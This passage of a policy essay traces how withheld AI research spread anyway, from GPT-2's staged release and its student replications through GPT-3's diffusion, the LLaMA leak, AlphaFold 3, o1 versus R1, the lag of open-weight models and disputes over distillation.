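Both kinds of restriction could start before anyone submits a paper. The NSABB urged this in 2012, arguing that researchers and officials should deal with possible misuse before a manuscript is ready. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it and shows malicious people which methods experts consider most dangerous.

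Reviewers would still have to decide which tier each dataset belongs in. The NSABB's 18 voting members had Fouchier's manuscript and could question him in person, yet they split 12 to 6 over how dangerous it was. First assessments can also be wrong. In October 2013 a cautious reviewer would have put the type H sequence in the strictest tier, but by December 2014 government scientists thought it safe to publish. A tier system therefore needs set dates for reviewing each restriction and must give someone outside the original team enough access to test whether the danger is real.

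## GPT-2 and GPT-3: staged release and replication, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI had to judge how dangerous its text generator GPT-2 was before anyone outside the company had used it, a problem much like the one Fouchier's reviewers had faced. The company withheld the full model for nearly nine months while it watched for harm, and two students released a close copy during that time. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, cost far more to train, and nearly two years passed before another developer shared a model that matched it.

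By 2024, training a model comparable to GPT-2 cost around $20, and anyone could download much larger models (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 can continue any passage a user gives it by repeatedly predicting the next word. According to OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, the largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages.

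OpenAI published a paper that explained how GPT-2 worked and listed the model's four sizes. It released the smallest model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. The paper explained that the dataset came from web pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, where the link had earned at least three points from other users, so anyone could collect pages by the same rule.

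The company called its decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected the decision to limit how many did so at first, giving people time to discuss the risks. In May it released a second model and began to call the approach staged release.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
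|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The sizes are OpenAI's later figures, which are slightly higher than those it first announced. The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each model's text. Going from 355 to 774 million weights raised the score by 0.65 points, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI gave this small gain as one reason for releasing the largest model. By this measure, the 774-million-weight model, public since August, was already nearly as convincing.

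A few outsiders had the full model earlier. OpenAI began sharing it with selected partners in May, and in August it named four institutions that were studying the model under a legal agreement. Cornell was testing whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was studying its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing how well software could detect its text.

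The danger of GPT-2 was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding it. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed members of OpenAI, including a senior one he calls Cameron. Colleagues had urged Cameron not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. Cameron also described the decision to withhold it as symbolic, because OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to withholding things before they built something more dangerous. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system. Cameron and others concluded that rivals were about to publicise the same ability and that OpenAI should do so first.

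### Feared misuse and reported misuse

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but a good text generator would make it cheap to do on a large scale.

OpenAI's partners confirmed that GPT-2 could be misused in some of the ways OpenAI had feared. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury researchers adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

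When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

That finding applies mainly to the smaller models. Few outsiders had anything as good as the largest model before late August, so the public was using weaker versions for most of the nine months that OpenAI watched. Anyone using GPT-2 to write fake news would also have had good reason to hide it. Still, people who badly wanted such a tool had access to a model half the size of the full one from August, and OpenAI found no campaign that used it in its monitoring.

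Critics complained from the start that OpenAI gave too little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. In February 2019 the EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built his own GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and would release it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google had lent him the chips for free, and he later told Shevlane that this computing power was worth around $43,000. He also told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need".

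The copy was much weaker than he had thought. With OpenAI's help, he measured it on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, and published the results in *Addendum*.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had released. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed the model's weakness on differences in his training setup and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training starts). OpenAI had not published all of these, so leaving out details did make a difference in this case, though it might not have lasted long. Leahy thought the faults were easy to fix, and Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's authors, told Shevlane that Leahy could probably have succeeded with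 more time and money.

Leahy decided not to release the model. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, told him more about how governments spread disinformation, which made Leahy take the risk more seriously but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded him. Shlegeris thought releasing this model would do little direct harm, but he argued that AI researchers needed to accept caution as normal before somebody built a truly dangerous system. Leahy did not want to become the famous case of someone who refused to cooperate.

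For the first six months, GPT-2 stayed private largely because the other groups that could copy it chose not to publish. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a small version of its text generator, although it disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code but not the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity.

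### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer science students at Brown University, released OpenGPT-2, including its weights, on 22 August 2019. *OpenGPT-2* argued that if two master's students with no experience of language models could build the model, many others could too.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen started from the published Grover code and kept most of its hyperparameters, so they avoided the problem that had spoiled Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2. They rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, using OpenAI's rule for selecting them. They could not tell whether they had filtered the pages in the same way, and OpenAI's researchers did not answer their questions.

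Shevlane reports that on most tests OpenGPT-2 predicted text slightly less well than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest, and describes it as the first model of roughly equal performance to the largest GPT-2 that people could easily download. It appeared 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 75 days before OpenAI released the largest version. The students reconstructed the model from OpenAI's paper, using a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with its small model.

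Gokaslan and his colleagues put the cost at about $50,000, but that covers only one training run at cloud prices. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 of computing. The students trained ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

The students paid none of this cost, because Google had given them the computing too. Google sells time on its own chips, and for a while those chips were much easier to use for models like GPT-2 than Nvidia's. Gokaslan believed Google wanted researchers to publish papers showing this. The Google team asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid a repeat of the attention Leahy had attracted. OpenAI had counted on the cost of training to limit the number of copies, but a rival had a commercial reason to pay for them.

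In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, which let users choose the kind of text it produced, such as posts in the style of a conspiracy theory forum. Salesforce did not consult OpenAI's policy team first. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in full, it said it had kept to its original plan, even though others had published larger models, to give researchers a complete test of staged release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that those models had contributed to the decision to release.

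OpenAI did not release the full dataset with the model, and the students' substitute, OpenWebText, took its place. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in the busiest month. Gokaslan thought it had become a standard because OpenAI never published the original.

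### The dispute over detection

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 had done harm by slowing research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said such models were the best available tools for detecting the text they generated, so researchers needed GPT-2 to detect its output.

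Clark defended OpenAI in the same article by arguing that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that the company was creating one. That could make the exercise worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless. But it does not answer Cohen, because an experiment can teach people something and still delay useful research.

The evidence on Cohen's claim is mixed. OpenAI had given detection researchers a good deal to work with in May, when it published about 250,000 samples of text for each model and setting, including samples from the largest model. Its own detector later caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. OpenAI had built that detector on RoBERTa, a smaller model from Facebook, which suggests that researchers needed GPT-2's output more than its weights. (According to Brown University, OpenWebText had helped in the development of RoBERTa,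 so OpenAI's detector owed something to the students' replacement for its own unreleased data.)

But OpenAI also found that detectors did worse after someone adapted a model to a particular kind of text. Outsiders could not study that problem in the largest model without its weights, so Cohen was probably right that withholding them limited outside research.

Releasing the model sooner would not have quickly solved the problem of detecting generated text. OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use might need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. A detector that is right about human writing 95 per cent of the time would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts, compared with 1,000 at 99.9 per cent.

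Other researchers liked the precedent more than its use for GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that people would now see it as an option. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of Grover, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared the decision to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong, in remarks quoted by Willison.

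### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI let people use it only through its own service. In research done mainly in 2022 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. He called seven of them GPT-3-like, with similar or better abilities, and the other two were clearly weaker.

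Google's sister company DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Nobody shared an equally good model until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B. This deliberate replication scored about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. That only just met Cottier's standard for "equally good", which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

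Neither figure measures how long the public waited for an equivalent to GPT-3. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021, so outsiders did not know about the model for a year. Meta shared OPT-175B on request, and Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get it. BigScience, an international project, released its BLOOM model to everybody later in 2022, but BLOOM resembled GPT-3 rather than replicating it. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that, as late as 15 November 2022, nobody could freely download a model indisputably better than GPT-3. The delay was therefore 23 months if vetted access counts as public, and possibly longer if it does not.

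The main barrier to replicating GPT-3 was computing power. Cottier estimated that OpenAI used about $49 million of computing on the model, including experiments and failed attempts, though he thought it could have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. He put the typical cost of salaries for such a project at $1.7 million and the cost of collecting GPT-3's raw data at $660,000. The next biggest barrier was finding skilled people, because a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training large models and few people had any.

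The computing needed to match GPT-3 quickly became cheaper. Cottier estimates that Meta's whole project used about $6 million of computing, an eighth of OpenAI's total. Newer chips were up to six times as efficient, and other developers had published software and advice for training large models. DeepMind then published a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text, which cut the computing needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by a further factor of about three. Keeping its own weights private gave OpenAI no control over these improvements.

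Even so, Meta needed only about 11 weeks to build OPT-175B. Most of the 23 months passed before any company with enough money and skill tried to replicate GPT-3 and share the result. A volunteer group called EleutherAI did try, with free use of chips from the computing company CoreWeave, but the model the group released in February 2022 had only 20 billion weights.

### Publicity as an accelerator

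Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of free computing and open software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but in his view they weren't convinced that a very large model would be so useful until they saw GPT-3. He guesses that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work on larger models forward by six months. This fits Gidney's argument that an announcement helps rivals because they learn from it that a solution exists.

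Interest in GPT-3 surged when people with access to OpenAI's service began posting examples of what the model could do, rather than when the paper came out. Structured access therefore kept the weights private but drew attention to the discovery. A company that wants to slow its strongest rivals would also have to keep the results quiet, which is hard to do while selling the product.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper back for four months and that DeepMind held the Gopher paper back for nine, counting from when each could have been ready. He thinks both did so partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and that both delays probably slowed its spread significantly. A senior member of OpenAI said in an interview that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper, but that a few months "doesn't really count".

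### What the missing pieces were worth

Cottier also estimated the value of each component that a developer can publish or withhold. All nine developers in his study had published their hyperparameters, the design of the model and details of how they trained it. Most withheld the training code and the data. Cottier was 90 per cent sure that each range in the table contained the true value.

| Figure | Best estimate | Range | Basis |
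|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a better model than GPT-3 | 7 months | – | Recorded dates |
| Time until someone shared an equal | 23 months | – | Recorded dates and test scores |
| Delay to the GPT-3 paper | 4 months | not given | Judgement |
| Delay to the Gopher paper | 9 months | not given | Judgement from recorded dates |
| Computing cost saved by knowing the hyperparameters | 8% | 1–20% | Judgement |
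| Time lost without training code, EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months | Judgement |
| Time lost without training code, Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks | Judgement |
| Time lost without data and the code to process it, EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks | Judgement |
| Time to rediscovery if the papers had not appeared | 6 months | 1–18 months | Judgement |

These numbers relied heavily on judgement, as the 8 per cent estimate shows. Cottier first guessed that finding good hyperparameters takes 35 per cent of a project's computing. A researcher who had trained large models told him it was perhaps 10 per cent. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own, which produced about 16 per cent. He then halved that because a team without GPT-3's settings could have borrowed settings from other published models.

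His estimates of time are also uncertain. He says in his summary that copying GPT-3's hyperparameters saved EleutherAI one month, but in his detailed discussion he puts it at two weeks. He warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that he generalised from a few cases in one narrow field. About 30 experts answered his questions, but nobody ran an experiment to check their answers.

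Even the high estimates suggest that withholding the code and data did little to delay a well-funded company. The missing code delayed Meta by at most six weeks out of 23 months. EleutherAI was delayed more, by perhaps three months in all on a project of about 14 months. Leahy's failed copy of GPT-2 also suggests that missing settings hurt beginners most, though even he thought he had found the problem quickly. The weights were worth much more than the code and data, because anyone without them had to pay for the training again.

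Cottier expected developers to start publishing less. He gave a 70 per cent chance that the three leading developers would become more secretive on average, and they soon did.

### If OpenAI had published nothing

The last row of the table concerns independent rediscovery. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another group would have taken six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months, to build a model as capable as GPT-3 or to find the scaling laws behind it. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more weights, data and computing.

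A separate calculation shows how uncertain any such answer must be. Cottier estimated in three ways how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 had arrived:

- The average growth in computing used for AI training pointed to a model of its size 25 months later.
- The same trend, adjusted because the biggest projects usually run well above the average, pointed to two months later.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

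He weighted these at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, so the combined estimate is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. The estimate depends heavily on the weights, because the first two methods differ by almost two years even though they use the same data.

If the six-month estimate is roughly right, another well-funded laboratory would have made the discovery within about six months even if OpenAI had published nothing. That is much shorter than the 23 months that passed before Meta shared an equivalent model, but that laboratory might well have kept its model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. Meta's release let many researchers have a copy. They were the people most affected by OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights, while publishing the paper mostly made a difference to DeepMind and Google.

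Cottier suspected that OpenAI had published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, but he lacked the evidence to be confident. The senior member of OpenAI described the wait as tense because another laboratory could have published first at any time.

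## What AI companies stopped publishing, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published the model's size, design and training settings. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld those as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes a few sentences to how it made the model. GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in public and licensed text, then adjusted it using people's feedback on its answers. The company gave no other details about how it made the model, not even how much computing it used.

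OpenAI did disclose one finding that was useful to rivals. It trained much smaller models, fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c to their results, and used it to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. Here L is the model's error, C is the computing used to train it, and a, b and c are constants. The forecast was accurate even though the small models had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI's chart set GPT-4's computing at 1, so readers could see that the method worked but not how much computing GPT-4 had used. The result was still encouraging for any company wondering whether a far larger model would be worth its cost.

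OpenAI gave two reasons for omitting details about GPT-4, competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever put competition first. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that GPT-4 was "not easy to develop" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. In *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a Stanford eCorner clip from that April, he argued that open release keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI, but would be irresponsible for very powerful models. He did not think existing models were that powerful, so safety alone does not explain the omissions.

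### The forecast of growing secrecy

In 2022, Cottier correctly expected the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, to publish less. The developers of the nine models he studied had almost always disclosed the models' design and training settings. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stopped disclosing even the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models released that year, 80 came without their training code and 4 with open-source training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without training code.

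When a company doesn't publish how much computing it used, outsiders can often estimate the amount roughly from its hardware and how heavily it ran that hardware. These estimates have kept rising. Reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion weights for three years, probably because the companies with the largest models stopped reporting their sizes.

AI companies became more open in 2024, then more secretive in 2025. A team from Stanford and other universities scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers had become more open between October 2023 and May 2024, with their score on computing rising from 17 per cent of the available points to 51 per cent. The average total then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025).

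Part of that fall occurred because the team revised its criteria in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Ranks among the six companies scored in all three editions are a better guide, because the new criteria applied to all of them. In Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), Meta fell from first of the six in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Meta had not published a technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5.

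Google DeepMind also reportedly made it harder for its scientists to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and the company could hold certain papers back for six months (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). It blocked others entirely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*).

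Unlike the embargoes on software flaws, DeepMind's embargo was meant to protect its lead, according to the newspaper's sources. Cottier thought DeepMind had already held back its Gopher paper for nine months in 2021, but delay seems to have since become a standing policy. The reports do not show how many papers the policy affected.

Younger companies publish little in the first place. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues looked for papers led by staff at 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than a billion dollars. More than half had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts or company reports, where many AI companies announce their results, so it understates what they disclose.

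The same article suggests a commercial reason. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google published the transformer design in 2017 and patented parts of it, but its competitors built their businesses on the design without paying Google.

Withheld details also cause problems for scientists who use commercial models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Researchers can still use a closed model to show that something is possible or to suggest an answer that people can check. Closed models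 are much less useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does, because researchers cannot separate the model from the hidden instructions and filters around it.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about them, to protect their trade secrets.

### The LLaMA leak

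Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Its paper described the models' design, data sources and training. Meta restricted only the weights, which it shared on request with approved researchers. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

The restriction lasted seven days. Training the largest model took three weeks on about 2,000 specialised chips, but anyone with the link could copy the trained model.

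Meta asked websites to take down copies of its first Llama model. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes.

### A number withheld at OpenAI's request

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published by Carlini and colleagues in March 2024, showed that customers of some commercial AI services could learn facts about the models behind them. The team had told the companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google had changed their services. The team also worked out a figure for the internal size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request.

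The paper came out on 11 March. Three days later, Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California published their own estimate of the same figure. They could hardly have done the research and written it up in three days, so they seem to have worked it out independently.

The redaction therefore achieved almost nothing, but little was at stake, since no one could copy the model from the figure alone. OpenAI's changes to its service probably protected the company better, because they also made it harder for people who had read neither paper to get the same information about later models.

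### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they attach to other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without the code or the weights, although *Nature* normally expects authors to provide their code. Scientists could use it through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and did not allow commercial work. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and within days DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

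The AlphaFold 3 paper outlined the program's steps in detail, and several companies used the outline to build their own versions without waiting for DeepMind's code. By early September 2024, the Chinese technology company Baidu and Chai Discovery, a San Francisco start-up, had released models with roughly similar accuracy. DeepMind released its code on 11 November, 187 days after the paper, and offered the weights to academics who applied for them.

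Academics had a comparable system after about four months. Drug companies that wanted to run and modify the system themselves had to wait longer, because the early copies, like DeepMind's own code, came with licences that ruled out commercial use. On 17 November, an MIT-led team released Boltz-1, which anyone could use for any purpose. If DeepMind withheld the code to protect Isomorphic's head start over other drug developers, this worked for about six months.

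The authors had made this reconstruction fairly easy by publishing an outline. Leaving that out as well would have slowed the reconstruction, but *Nature*'s readers would then have had little way to judge the work.

### o1 and R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model works through a problem at length before answering, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also said that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. But it did not publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons for hiding the full text included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor it for signs of bad behaviour.

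The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, with its weights, its full reasoning and a paper on how the company had trained it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the training method, GRPO. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, a set of rules scores them, and training favours those that score higher than the rest. This removes the need for a second model to judge each answer.

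By February, R1 was almost level with o1 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. R1 scored 1,400 and o1 scored 1,405. By the usual chess formula, o1 would win about 50.7 per cent of the votes between the two.

It is hard to say whether DeepSeek rediscovered OpenAI's method or reconstructed it. DeepSeek described GRPO in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it did not get that part from OpenAI's announcement. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published its account of a similar model the same day DeepSeek released R1.

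But both companies had read OpenAI's announcement by then, so they knew that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning and that more reinforcement learning kept helping. They would therefore have known where to invest. By the definitions used here, R1 is at least partly a reconstruction, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely the two methods match.

R1 made OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sound less sure about secrecy. Eleven days after its release, when asked whether OpenAI would publish more research, he said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* reports that he also said not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not a top priority.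 OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, but still came second-last among the six companies in December's transparency ranking.

| Case | What was withheld | Announced | Public equivalent | Time bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Weights | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Leak |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One figure for its size | 11 March 2024 | 14 March 2024 | 3 days | Independent rediscovery, as an estimate |
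| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights | 8 May 2024 | Early September 2024 | About 4 months | Reconstruction, then published by owners |
| o1 | Reasoning and training method | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Partly reconstruction, partly rediscovery |

All four intervals are far shorter than the 23 months that passed before Meta shared an equivalent of GPT-3. But these cases are well known partly because somebody caught up quickly.

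### How far open-weight models trail

Measurements of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid some of that bias because they cover the best models whether or not there was a famous disclosure. The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model's score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on its test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

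Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was about 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂(1.74)).

Open models are further behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more for misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

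The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

| Published | Source | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Many tests combined | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Many tests combined | 4 months |
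| August 2026 | Semafor | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. Arena ratings go back further and show the gap shrinking, then growing again. The last column of the next table applies the chess formula to the ratings in Stanford HAI's report.

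| Date | Best open-weight model | Points behind the best closed model | Votes the closed model should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |

GPT-4 was the leading closed model in May 2023. By August 2024, an open model nearly matched much newer closed models, so the public had a model about as good as the original GPT-4 within 17 months of GPT-4's release, even though OpenAI had not published how it made GPT-4.

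### What the lag leaves out

The lag measures how soon the public can download a model with similar abilities, not whether anyone has found a withheld method. A rival can reach the same score with different data, more computing power or a better idea of its own.

The count also starts too late, because it begins when a closed model is released, and the company may have been using the model privately for months by then. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before announcing it. Some open models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. Developers sometimes train on the questions in public tests, accidentally or deliberately, which raises a model's score without making it more useful.

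Companies withheld much more in 2025 than in 2020, yet the public waited months for an equivalent model instead of nearly two years. Far more companies could afford to train large models by 2025, and several wanted to give the results away, so the shorter wait doesn't show that secrecy had no effect. Without the secrecy, open models might have trailed by even less.

Releasing an open model does not necessarily make public the knowledge behind it either. People can use and adapt such a model without being able to make one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Stanford found that open developers disclosed more than closed ones on average, but that three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, were "quite opaque".

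Rivals can also learn unpublished methods by hiring the people who know them. In mid-2025 Meta recruited several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Trapit Bansal, a contributor to o1. Employees who leave aren't allowed to take files or disclose trade secrets, but they can still remember which experiments failed. Sharing knowledge through hiring leaves little public evidence, and it mostly helps companies that can pay very high salaries.

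### Distillation

A company can also copy abilities from a rival's stronger model without learning how the rival produced them, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. An early example was Vicuna-13B, the leading open model of May 2023. Its developers took one of Meta's LLaMA models and trained it further on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They estimated that this training cost around $300. Vicuna still lost badly to GPT-4.

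Distillation works better when the stronger model's reasoning is visible. When DeepSeek released R1, it demonstrated this by training six smaller models on R1's outputs. One solved 73 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same small model by reinforcement learning instead. This helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which would have been valuable training material for competitors.

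OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that the web pages they trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. As more of this text appears online, it becomes harder to avoid some accidental distillation or to prove that a company distilled a model on purpose.

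The dispute later reached governments. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. Developers everywhere do distil their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, and the American complaint is about copying without permission.

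Sources also disagree about how much distillation explains the short lag. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, makes the model that trailed by only 93 days in December. R1's published method shows that Chinese laboratories can also make their own advances, so a short lag does not prove copying.

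If the official is right, American companies would gain little by publishing even less about their methods, because distillation does not depend on their papers. To prevent it, they would have to restrict who can use their models and how much, which is difficult for companies that sell access.

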